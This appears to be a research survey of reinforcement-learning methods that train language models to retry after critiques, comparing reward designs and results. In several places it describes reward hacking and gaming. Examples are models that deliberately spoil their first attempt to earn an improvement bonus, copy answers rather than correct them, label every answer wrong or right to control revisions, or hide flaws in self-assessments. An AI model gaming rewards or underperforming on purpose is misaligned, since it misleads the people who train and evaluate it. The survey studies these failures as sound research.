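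The trained verifier can also contradict itself. In a problem about a slow watch, it correctly rejected the policy's answer. But its critique called the policy's figure of 140 hours wrong and then derived the same figure. It came close to the real mistake only in the last sentence, where it noted that the correction depends on the actual time elapsed.

Wu and Raghunathan measured what the critiques add by replacing the verifier's verdicts with the correct verdict on each answer. Their baseline was a fixed message that the solution appeared to be incorrect. On the hard set, the untrained model's critiques added 5.2 points to this baseline by the final round, and the trained verifier's critiques added another 3.2. Critiques therefore help beyond the verdict, but more than half of the gain came without training the verifier.

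### Training the policy inside the loop

Those experiments did not update the policy. In what they call verifier-in-the-loop training, Wu and Raghunathan freeze the verifier and update the policy with a reward that depends on the last answer. They started from a policy that had stopped improving under ordinary answer-only training. Their method raised its first-attempt accuracy from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard ones. Continuing the ordinary training instead brought no gain.

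With the verifier present at test time, the policy reached 27.3% on the hardest problems by the final round, compared with 16.1% after longer ordinary training. The paper describes the longer run as matched in training steps in one place and matched in compute in another, but these differ because a step with several attempts per episode generates more text.

The improvement in first attempts needs explaining, since the reward doesn't ask for it. A policy that always repaired its mistakes would earn as much as one that made none. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that learning from critiques builds more general reasoning skills. A comparison across both problem sets tests how much this depends on the trained verifier:

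| Training | First-attempt accuracy | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until it stopped improving | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with the policy as its own verifier | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

When the policy criticized its own work, without any reference solutions, its first attempts improved by 6.1 points, versus 7.5 with the trained verifier. After 20 rounds, the trained verifier led self-criticism by 3.9 points, compared with 1.4 on first attempts. Most of the first-attempt improvement seems to have come from practice at revising, and a smaller part from the better critiques.

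### When to retry, and what to tell the policy

Other methods differ in the critic they use and the number of attempts they allow. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows two attempts and uses a critic with 235 billion parameters for a policy with 8 billion. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o as the critic and allows up to two retries. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the policy diagnose its own attempts. CIPO, the method in *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026), has no critic.

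| Method | What triggers a retry | What the policy sees |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | a wrong first answer | its attempt and a critique of under 200 words, ending with a verdict |
| Li and colleagues | eight wrong answers out of eight | one critique that merges comments on all eight, but not the attempts |
| Shi and colleagues | the policy's own judgment that it failed, or succeeded inefficiently | everything before the mistake, plus its own diagnosis |
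| Ren and colleagues | selection for replay, whether right or wrong | the attempt, labeled "correctness unknown" |

All four beat ordinary GRPO in most of their tests. These are some of the results:

| Method | Test and policy | GRPO | With retries in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.6% | 56.7% |
| Li and colleagues | eight benchmarks, Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 68.4% |
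| Li and colleagues | eight benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 46.2% |
| Shi and colleagues | Math500, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2% | 65.8% |
| Ren and colleagues | six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B | 61.1% | 64.4% |

The GRPO figure for Ren and colleagues comes from their best GRPO run, which sampled twice as many attempts per problem to match CIPO's extra sampling. Another of their baselines, which also rewards the reasoning process, reached 62.9%. Song, Li, Ren and their colleagues all tested single attempts with no outside critique, so their gains persist without a verifier. Shi and colleagues aim for the same result by leaving the diagnosis out of the training input, so that the policy is trained to continue correctly from the point of the mistake without being told about it.

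R3L's results are less consistent with other models. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model completed 49.5% of tasks after training with R3L and 52.1% after training with GRPO. R3L's retries also work better on some tasks than others. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on its original attempt in 73.9% of retries on ALFWorld but only 27.1% on competition mathematics.

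### Moving the correction into the first attempt

Song and colleagues found that a policy can learn to use critiques without getting better at first attempts. They compared ordinary GRPO, GRPO with a critique and a second attempt, and two methods of their own. The scores are for first attempts:

| Test | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Learning from the retry | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
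| Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

They conclude that simply adding a second attempt does little to improve the first. Binary Matrix, a puzzle about distances in a grid of zeros and ones, is a large exception that they don't discuss. Wu and Raghunathan's result also conflicts with this conclusion, since their policy's first attempts improved without any special technique. Their policy had already stopped improving under ordinary training and practiced only on hard problems, so the loop may have had more to add. But ordinary training had stalled on Shortest Path too, and the second attempt made no difference there.

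Song and colleagues' first method takes the solution the policy wrote after reading the critique and trains the policy to write it from the problem alone. In the circle problem, three of the eight first attempts give the right answer. If the other five all succeed on their retry, comparing the retries with one another gives each an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts, so each successful retry gets an advantage of 1 − 0.375, or +0.625. The signal disappears only when all the first attempts are correct.

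The second method keeps the two-attempt training but also trains the policy to predict the critique of its own attempt. The policy can then learn from every token of the critique, even when no attempt succeeds.

Part of the improvement may come from critiques that reveal the answer. Song and colleagues print three example retries, and in two of them the critique contains the answer. One critique lists every cell on the shortest path, and the other corrects the last addition to 56,841, the final answer. Training the policy to reproduce such a retry without help is close to teaching it the larger model's solution. Li and colleagues instruct their critic not to reveal the final answer or write out a full solution.

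MulFeRL has the same problem with uniform success. If a critique turns eight failures into a mix of right and wrong attempts, GRPO can compare the new attempts. If all eight are right, GRPO has nothing to compare. MulFeRL then pairs each new attempt with an earlier failure and trains the policy to prefer the new one, using direct preference optimization, a standard technique for learning from pairs. Without these pairs, the 4-billion-parameter policy's average fell from 68.4% to 66.0%.

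R3L restarts from the step that the policy identified as the mistake, so the original and the retry share their opening steps. The update excludes those steps, because they can't be the reason one attempt did better. R3L also triples the advantage of successful attempts so that the many failures on hard tasks don't dominate the update. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, removing the reflection and the retries, and therefore the exclusion of shared steps, reduced GSM8K accuracy from 72.1% to 56.2%. GRPO scored 47.4%. On ALFWorld, the version without reflection and retries still reached 89.4%, compared with 92.8% for the full method and 72.0% for GRPO, so most of the improvement over GRPO there had little to do with retries.

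### How much depends on the critique

Li and colleagues varied only the critic. The Qwen3-4B policy averaged 61.3% after ordinary GRPO. It reached 63.4% with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, 65.6% with a frozen copy of its own starting version, 67.0% with GPT-4o-mini and 68.4% with GPT-4o. The frozen copy therefore produced about 60% of the gain that GPT-4o did, in line with Wu and Raghunathan's finding that self-criticism achieves much of what a better verifier does.

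CIPO suggests that a retry can help even if nobody explains the mistake. The policy reads an earlier attempt, without being told whether it is right, and writes eight new solutions. Ren and colleagues argue that the success rate of these retries distinguishes between kinds of failure. An attempt with a slip in its last line is easy to repair, so many of the new solutions succeed, while an attempt with the wrong approach usually leads to more failures. CIPO improved on GRPO by 3.3 to 4.7 points, depending on the baseline. It also raised the average pass@32 on three competition tests to 85.6%, from 79.4% for the best GRPO run, so the policy was solving problems it would otherwise have missed in 32 tries.

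The content of the critique matters more in Song and colleagues' experiments. When they replaced the critique with one sentence on whether the answer was correct, learning from the retry worked clearly worse on both Knights and Knaves and mathematics. Their critic was far stronger than the policy and sometimes supplied the answer, so its critiques contained more useful information than a small model's criticism of its own work.

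### What happens to a lucky guess

Song and colleagues' training program ends the episode as soon as the answer is right, so flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer never receives a critique. They noticed that on the Shortest Path task, the policy under ordinary GRPO answered "infeasible" whatever the grid looked like. If about 38% of the test grids have no path, this alone would explain the scores of 38.5% and 38.4%. In one of their examples, the policy overlooks an open cell, declares the grid infeasible, and receives a critique because a path exists. The same reasoning on a grid without a path would earn the full reward.

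A retry can also create a lucky guess. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, the policy has to work out which of five people always tell the truth and which always lie. Its first attempt assumes that one speaker is truthful, and the critic correctly calls this circular. The second attempt restates all five statements and gives the right answer, supposedly by elimination, but without eliminating anything. This is a miracle step, because the policy left out the short derivation that leads to the answer. The first of Song and colleagues' methods would train the policy to produce this miracle step on the first attempt.

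MulFeRL has a similar blind spot. If seven attempts fail and the eighth succeeds by a lucky guess, the group is mixed, so the program doesn't request a critique, and ordinary GRPO gives the lucky guess the maximum advantage of +2.65.

Wu and Raghunathan's verifier could in principle send back a solution that reaches the right answer by luck, because its teacher might detect that the reasoning departs from the reference solution. But the reward for verdicts counts that rejection as an error. In one of their examples, the trained verifier rejects a solution for assuming without proof that a triangle is equilateral. The reward counts this rejection as correct because the answer was wrong. If the triangle had been equilateral, the assumption would still have been unjustified, but the verifier would have been rewarded for accepting the solution.

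In R3L, the policy can retry an attempt that it judges successful but inefficient. This comes closer to sending back a right answer, though the critique is about wasted steps rather than unsound reasoning. The paper's ablations don't separate these retries from retries of failed attempts.

CIPO does send right answers back, at a target share of 20% to 80% of the attempts it replays. The program selects them by their answers and by how often the policy solves the problem, and ignores their reasoning. The reward for a new attempt is:

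| Earlier attempt | New answer right | New answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 |

If CIPO replays the 2πr attempt, a new solution earns a reward of 1 whether it repeats 2πr or switches to πr². The label "correctness unknown" gives the policy a reason to check the derivation, but the reward depends only on keeping the same final answer.

Removing the penalty for spoiling a right answer lowered the average by 7 points, to 57.4%, which is below ordinary GRPO. This drop may not show how dangerous it is to send right answers back, because by the paper's own formulas the penalty shouldn't directly affect the updates. GRPO compares each new attempt only with others that started from the same earlier attempt. If that earlier attempt was right, a right new attempt earns 1, and a wrong one earns −1 with the penalty or 0 without it. Dividing by the standard deviation makes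 the advantages identical with or without the penalty. The penalty can still act indirectly, because the program tends to replay more right answers when their average reward falls below 0.8. To reach that average, the policy must preserve 90% of them with the penalty but only 80% without it. It is unclear whether this accounts for all 7 points, and some of the drop may be variation between runs.

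None of these five papers tests whether sending back a right answer with flawed reasoning works better than withholding its reward. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' comparison of their method, MulFeRL, with an earlier one, Critique-GRPO. They say Critique-GRPO uses many of its critiques on attempts that are already right, and MulFeRL beat it by 4.7 points with the 4-billion-parameter policy. But the two methods also differ in how many retries they allow and how they learn from them, and lucky guesses count as successes in the scores.

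A direct test would give both designs the same policy, problems and verifier, and about the same computation. It would have to base both rewards on the reasoning as well as the answer, and count only first attempts with sound reasoning, as CoT-Pass@K does.

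## How to reward a model that gets a second attempt

When an episode has only one attempt, rewarding the episode is the same as rewarding the attempt. But with a retry, an episode can succeed even though its first attempt was wrong, as when the policy answers 16π to the circle problem, reads a critique and then answers 4π. The designer has to decide which part of the text to reward.

Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right, and 0 if they are wrong. These are the main rules, with the reward for each outcome (two wrong answers earn 0 under all of them):

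| What earns reward | Formula | Wrong, then right | Right twice | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last attempt | r₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every attempt | r₁ + r₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The improvement | r₂ − r₁ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Every attempt, plus a bonus for improvement | r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), with α = 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Rewarding only the last attempt gives the policy no reason to succeed earlier, while rewarding every attempt favors being right from the start. Rewarding only the improvement favors a bad first attempt followed by a good one. The bonus does the same when α is above 1 and the total reward is applied to the whole episode. Another option is to assign r₂ only to the tokens of a reflection that the policy writes between its attempts.

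### Why the second answer becomes a copy of the first

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered this problem in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their method, SCoRe, trains a policy to correct itself without outside feedback. After every first attempt, right or wrong, the policy reads a fixed message that there might be an error and writes a second attempt.

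Without training in self-correction, Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on its second attempt. Its accuracy on MATH fell from 52.6% to 41.4% because it corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems but changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

Kumar and colleagues then trained a policy with reward for the second attempt only. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not, because the policy learned to leave its answer unchanged. On the training problems, a good first answer followed by a copy gets the same reward as a real correction. Copying is also easier to learn. If the untrained model had simply copied its first answers, its second-attempt accuracy would have risen from 41.4% to 52.6% at once. A policy that only copies gets no practice at correcting its answers.

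SCoRe responds in two stages. Stage I rewards the second attempt but holds the first one in place:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[r_2 - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's first attempts at problem *x* have moved from the original model's, and a large β penalizes that movement heavily. Since the first attempts can hardly improve, copying them in the second attempt can earn no more than the original accuracy. The policy has to correct mistakes to earn more. Stage II lifts the strict constraint and trains both attempts, with a reward of r₁ for the first and r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) for the second.

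| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

The change from losing 11.2 points on the second attempt to gaining 4.4 came mostly from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model trained with SCoRe did this on 1.4% of problems instead of 15.8%, while the share it fixed rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, though it also had fewer mistakes to fix. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fixes rose more, from 7.9% to 15.2%. However, training on single attempts gave better first answers on MATH, which matters for a policy that won't get a second attempt.

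The improvement bonus could have taught the policy to fail on purpose on its first attempt. SCoRe avoids this by scoring each attempt separately, so the first attempt receives r₁ whatever happens next. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) notes that rewarding only the difference between attempts may lead a model to degrade its first answer. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports that this happened during the development of its system, in which a model answers, faces a challenge and then answers again. The paper therefore checks that first-answer accuracy does not fall in its final runs.

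### Retrying only after a wrong answer

If the episode continues only after a wrong answer, copying the previous answer no longer earns a reward. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. The program randomly sets a limit of one to five attempts, and after each wrong answer it reports the error and the number of attempts left to the model. A right answer earns +1 whichever attempt it comes on, a wrong answer in the right format earns −0.5, and anything else earns −1.

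The policy trained on multiple attempts averaged 45.6% across five mathematics tests with one attempt and 52.5% with two. The same model trained on single attempts scored 42.3% with one attempt and 43.2% with two. The two-attempt scores depend on using an answer key to signal when the policy is wrong, and a user would rarely have one.

The gain on first attempts is less secure. It comes entirely from two short competitions, the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC, where it amounts to six problems. On MATH500, accuracy was 73.4% after multi-attempt training and 75.4% after ordinary training, a loss of ten problems. Accuracy on OlympiadBench was also lower after multi-attempt training, at 33.9% compared with 37.5%.

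Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Correct*, study how to divide the credit in such a loop. If the policy succeeds on the first attempt with probability p₁, and on a retry with probability p₂, its overall chance of success is

$$P = p_1 + (1-p_1)\,p_2$$

One more point of first-attempt accuracy raises P by only 1 − p₂ points, because a retry would have rescued some of those failures anyway. Their calibrated rule therefore scores each attempt on its own answer and multiplies its advantage by the estimated chance that all later attempts fail:

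$$w_i = \prod_{j=i+1}^{K}(1-\hat{p}_j)$$

Here *K* is the maximum number of attempts. Suppose the verifier sends back the five wrong attempts at the circle problem and the policy repairs three of them. Then the estimated p₂ is 0.6, so first attempts get a weight of 0.4.

| Tokens in | Last answer pays for everything | Each attempt on its own | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right first attempts | +0.58 | +1.29 | +0.52 |
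| Wrong first attempts, later repaired | +0.58 | −0.77 | −0.31 |
| Wrong first attempts, never repaired | −1.73 | −0.77 | −0.31 |
| Successful retries | +0.58 | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| Failed retries | −1.73 | −1.22 | −1.22 |

In the first column, training reinforces 16π as strongly as 4π if a repair follows. In experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH and on mazes, scoring each attempt on its own produced the best first attempts, while the calibrated rule produced the best retries and the highest overall success.

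Ildiz and colleagues call the uncalibrated rule biased, which is correct if the goal is success within *K* attempts. The bias is useful if the verifier will be absent after training, because it favors first attempts. However, on an artificial path-finding task with a very strict checker, the rule did worse than rewarding the last answer, perhaps because it penalizes failed first attempts that help the next one succeed.

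### Letting the policy decide whether to revise

A policy can also act as its own verifier. In *S2r*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to alternate between solving and checking until a solution passed its check. They first fine-tuned each model on 3,000 to 5,000 worked examples of this behavior, then compared two rewards. The outcome-level reward gives the whole text +1 if the last solution is right and −1 otherwise. The process-level reward scores each solution on whether its answer is right and each check on whether its verdict is right. The process-level method compares each step only with steps that came after the same sequence of successes and failures.

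| Average over seven tests | Fine-tuned only | Process-level | Outcome-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 38.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 42.4 | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.3 | 62.0 | 62.4 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that outcome-level reward is generally better but suggest that process-level reward may suit weaker models. The Llama result contradicts that suggestion. Llama was the weakest of the three models after fine-tuning, and it was the only one to show a clear difference, which favored outcome-level reward. Reinforcement learning contributed less than the headline figure implies. Fine-tuning raised the MATH500 score from 51.0% to 81.6%, and outcome-level training added another 2.8 points.

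Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, skip the fine-tuning. Their policy writes an attempt, checks it, and revises only if it judges the answer wrong. Each attempt earns 1 for a right answer, each check earns 1 for a right verdict, and a revision also earns the improvement bonus with α = 1. No reward flows back from a later turn to an earlier one. They tested what happens without parts of this rule:

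| Change | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|
| Revise every time | repeat its first answer |
| Let later rewards flow back | call every answer wrong, to get another attempt |
| Reward only the final output | call every answer right, so that it never revises |
| Give the first attempt no reward | write a throwaway first answer, which is easy to judge wrong |

The last row gives Jiang and colleagues' explanation for that collapse, another case of a policy sacrificing its first attempt. The third row seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' success with outcome-level reward. Their fine-tuning may have preserved the model's habit of revising. They also rewarded the last solution, whereas this version of PAG rewards the last output even when that is only a verdict.

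The gains from the full method are modest. These are accuracies on the first attempt and after any revision:

| Policy and test | Trained on one attempt | Always revises | SCoRe | PAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 61.6 → 62.4 | 62.1 → 64.0 | 61.9 → 63.9 | 62.2 → 65.2 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH500 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four tests | 34.7 → 35.5 | 35.8 → 36.9 | 34.8 → 37.4 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

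SCoRe, which Jiang and colleagues had to reimplement, did no better than always revising on the first two rows. PAG's clearest benefit is in checking answers. The accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts on its own answers rose from 30.3% to 81.7%, although it still marked about a third of its wrong answers correct.

### Rewarding only the reflection

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) uses the narrowest rule. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong and tries again. If the retry succeeds, GRPO rewards only the tokens of the explanation and gives every token in both attempts an advantage of zero. The aim is to teach the model to reflect in general, rather than to teach it answers to particular problems.

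First attempts improved anyway. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that equals a target value, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score rose from 31.7% to 41.6% on the first try and from 38.0% to 50.3% on the second. On a test of writing correct function calls, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's score rose from 66.4% to 72.2% on the first try and from 69.4% to 77.3% on the second. Its two-try score was slightly higher than the 76.6% scored by a model ten times its size without this training.

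Part of the effect may be ordinary practice at the task. Training would also reinforce reflections that work out the solution, since they make the retry succeed. However, Bensal and colleagues found that reflections became shorter and more general, which is evidence against this explanation. They compared their models only with untrained ones, so the results don't show whether this rule beats ordinary GRPO on the same problems.

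*MM-ReCoder* (2026), on writing code that reproduces a chart, describes a similar effect. In its first phase, the model writes several revisions of one shared first attempt. Training treats that attempt only as context, yet first attempts still improved. Practice at revising also improved first attempts in Wu and Raghunathan's loop.

### The incentive to lean on the verifier

These spillovers don't remove the incentive to rely on help. If a wrong first attempt leads to a successful retry with probability p₂, and a success on the retry earns γ instead of 1, then being right the first time is worth only

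$$1 - \gamma\,p_2$$

The better the helper, the less extra reward the policy gets for solving the problem alone. If the helper rescues 90% of failures, the extra reward is 0.10 with no discount (γ = 1) and 0.28 with γ = 0.8.

*SocraticPO* (2026) tests this with a teacher that responds to the policy's mistakes. When answers corrected with the teacher's help earned full reward, the average score with the stronger teacher fell from 0.7624 to 0.7057, a larger drop than with the weaker teacher, as the formula would predict. A fixed discount of 0.8 gave 0.7406 and 0.7259 with the two teachers, both below the scores from the paper's own schedule, in which the discount depends on the step. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) also discounts late answers, with a reward of γ<sup>*t*</sup> for a right answer at turn *t*, and penalizes repeated answers.

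Guided Verifier, which comments on each step, charges much less for help. With Sun and colleagues' weights, a right answer earns 0.8, and one flagged step in *T* costs 0.1/*T*. If Δ*P* is the amount by which a correction raises the chance of a right answer, triggering the correction pays whenever

$$0.8\,\Delta P > \frac{0.1}{T} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Delta P > \frac{1}{8T}$$

In a ten-step solution, writing a doubtful step and getting it corrected raises expected reward if it improves the chance of a right answer by more than 1.25 percentage points. Suppose the policy could work carefully and be right 70% of the time, or write a doubtful step, get it corrected and be right 75% of the time. The second option gains 0.04 in expected reward from the higher accuracy and loses 0.01 for the corrected step. In a three-step solution the threshold is 4.2 points, so the longer the solution,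 the smaller the improvement needed to make a correction worthwhile.

Sun and colleagues argue that this dependence fades because the verifier adds less as the policy improves, until Δ*P* drops below the threshold and the penalty makes working alone more rewarding. They call this a mathematical guarantee, but they assume what they need to show, that the policy's unaided accuracy catches up with its aided accuracy. If the policy improves mainly at following corrections, Δ*P* can stay large.

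The penalty also leaves out some of the verifier's help, because it counts only flagged steps and the verifier also comments on steps it passes. The correction in the crossing-chords problem, for example, would have added nothing to the penalty.

GRPO's scaling offers some support for their view, because the flags alone determine the update when every episode succeeds. If half of eight successful episodes have one flagged step in ten, those episodes get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. But if two of the eight fail, with a reward of 0.2 each, the penalty has almost no effect. If four of the remaining six have a flag, they get an advantage of +0.57, compared with +0.60 for the other two. And if every episode needed the same number of corrections, the group would contain no episode with fewer corrections to learn from.

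Sun and colleagues' training curves show the share of flagged steps falling, which is consistent with the policy becoming more independent, but confirming that would require a score for the policy alone. Evidence from other kinds of help is mixed. *PATS* (2026) trained a small model on household tasks with written advice in its prompt, then removed the advice. The model assigned a higher probability to 24 successful solutions than a model trained without advice did, so it had absorbed some of the guidance. Restoring the advice still improved its performance, however. In *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026), two kinds of hints let a model fit its training problems in 60 or 70 steps instead of 170, but at the same level of fit, the hinted models did worse on the problems least like the training set. Zhang and colleagues found that their policies did improve when tested without the help given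 in training, but left the question of when this happens to future work.

### When the answer was right and the reasoning was not

When the verifier sends back a right answer, the model may change it to a wrong one, but SCoRe suggests that training can make this risk small. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed about 30% of its right answers to wrong ones when asked to look again. After training, it changed about 2%. However, SCoRe's reward depends only on the answers, so the model earns nothing extra for fixing flawed reasoning that happened to reach a right answer.

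PAG's reward has the same gap. Its prompt tells the model to check every step, but the reward for the model's verdict depends only on whether it judges the final answer correctly. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the model counts the two-digit primes whose digits add up to 8 and excludes 80 because it "is not a two-digit number". The count of three is still right, since 80 isn't prime. When the model checks its work, it misses the mistake, also leaves 80 out of its final list of two-digit numbers, and declares the answer correct, which earns full reward. If it had caught the error and called the answer wrong, its verdict would have earned nothing.

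To encourage a repair, the reward has to depend on the reasoning in the revision. Let a₁ and a₂ be 1 if the first and revised answers are right, and let s₂ be 1 if the verifier finds the revised reasoning sound. For a returned lucky guess, a₁ = 1, and the possible rules pay:

| Reward for the revision | Keeps the flaw | Repairs it | Spoils the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ + α(a₂ − a₁), with α = 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
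| a₂ × s₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ × (1 − w + w·s₂), with w = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The last rule rewards reasoning only when the answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends the same condition for rewards on a model's behavior. The guide reports that when those rewards were simply added to the accuracy reward, the total kept rising while accuracy fell.

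The weight *w* determines how much risk is worth taking. If a revision repairs the flaw with probability *c* and spoils the answer with probability *b*, trying pays when

$$c\,w > b\,(1-w)$$

At *w* = 0.5, trying to fix a flaw raises the expected reward if the attempt is more likely to repair the reasoning than to spoil a correct answer. At *w* = 0.1, a repair has to be more than nine times as likely as a spoiled answer. Under a₂ × s₂, which is the same as *w* = 1, the policy loses nothing by trying, because keeping the flaw earns zero anyway. But this rule is also the harshest when the verifier is wrong. If the verifier rejects a sound derivation twice, the policy earns nothing for a correct answer, which can train it to abandon a good method. At *w* = 0.5, it would keep half the reward.

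The flawed first attempt needs its own score, or a successful repair will reinforce it. Scored on its own answer and reasoning, the 2πr attempt gets −0.58, the same score as if the verifier had withheld the reward and ended the episode. The verifier can therefore withhold the reward for the first attempt and still send it back so the model can practice repairing it.

The revisions also need to be compared fairly, and *MM-ReCoder*'s shared first attempt could make that possible. Suppose the policy revises the 2πr attempt eight times. Five switch to πr² and get 4π, two keep 2πr, and one ends with a wrong answer. If only the answer counts, the five repairs and the two unchanged solutions all get +0.38. If the reasoning counts as well, the repairs get +0.77 and the other three get −1.29. None of the systems above combines these rules, so the combination's effect on lucky guesses is untested.

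## Proofs and code, where the reasoning is part of the output

A lucky guess is possible only when the task has a short answer that flawed reasoning can reach by accident. If the task is to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, the problem already states the conclusion, and every attempt ends with it. The verifier can't grade only the answer, because grading the output means grading the reasoning. The designer still has to choose between withholding reward from a flawed proof and sending it back.

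### A verifier for written proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and to check them. They trained the verifier first. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or serious gap. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and predicts the score. If the mathematicians' score is *s* and the prediction is *s′*, a correctly formatted analysis receives a reward of 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

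This reward has a loophole. On a proof that deserves 0, the verifier earns full reward for predicting 0 even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. In effect, the verifier has made a lucky guess of its own. Ding and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in FAPO by penalizing their judge for pointing to the wrong step. Shao and colleagues instead trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

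$$R_{\text{verifier}} = R_{\text{format}}\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where *m* is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis, from 0 to 1. On held-out proofs, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave these ratings itself, and the verifier had trained to raise them, so 0.96 may be too generous. Supervising the explanation does seem worthwhile, since Wu and Raghunathan's verifier helped only slightly when they trained it on verdicts alone.

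The meta-verifier catches invented flaws but not missed ones. Its instructions are to treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the score term penalizes a missed flaw, and only if the proof's label is right.

In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the human labels. The verifier wrote several analyses of each new proof, and the meta-verifier checked the ones that reported flaws. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof got a score of 1. A proof with a flaw that every analysis missed would therefore enter the training data labeled as perfect. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figures.

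### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The verifier's score then served as a reward for the policy. Shao and colleagues noticed that when the policy wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. For a correctly formatted response, the policy earns

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

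Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the policy's own score, and *m* rates the policy's analysis. If any flaws the policy reports are real, the formula gives:

| Verifier's score | Policy's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no flaws, scores itself 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | admits the flaw, scores itself 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | no flaws, scores itself 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | admits the flaw, scores itself 0 | 0.24 |
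| 0 | no flaws, scores itself 1 | 0.00 |

The policy scores higher for admitting a fatal flaw than for hiding it, but far higher for fixing it. The same grading applies to problems with a short answer, because the policy must also prove that the answer is right. The 2πr solution to the circle problem would presumably score 0.

The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a 1, the policy earns 1.00 for reporting no flaws and 0.76 for reporting the real one.

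### Revision in training and at test time

In training, DeepSeekMath-V2's policy submits one proof and one self-assessment. It is prompted to find and fix problems before submitting, but it doesn't get the proof back for another round. In this report's terms, DeepSeekMath-V2 withholds reward during training and sends proofs back only at test time.

Shao and colleagues tested two kinds of revision. In the simpler one, the policy receives its previous proof and self-assessment and tries again, until it gives its proof a perfect score or has made eight attempts. On 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the average score rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. Choosing the best of 32 such runs by the policy's own scores raised the result further, so the self-assessments carried some information about proof quality.

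The second procedure starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs using the flaws found, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 checks. With this search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Mathematicians graded these proofs.

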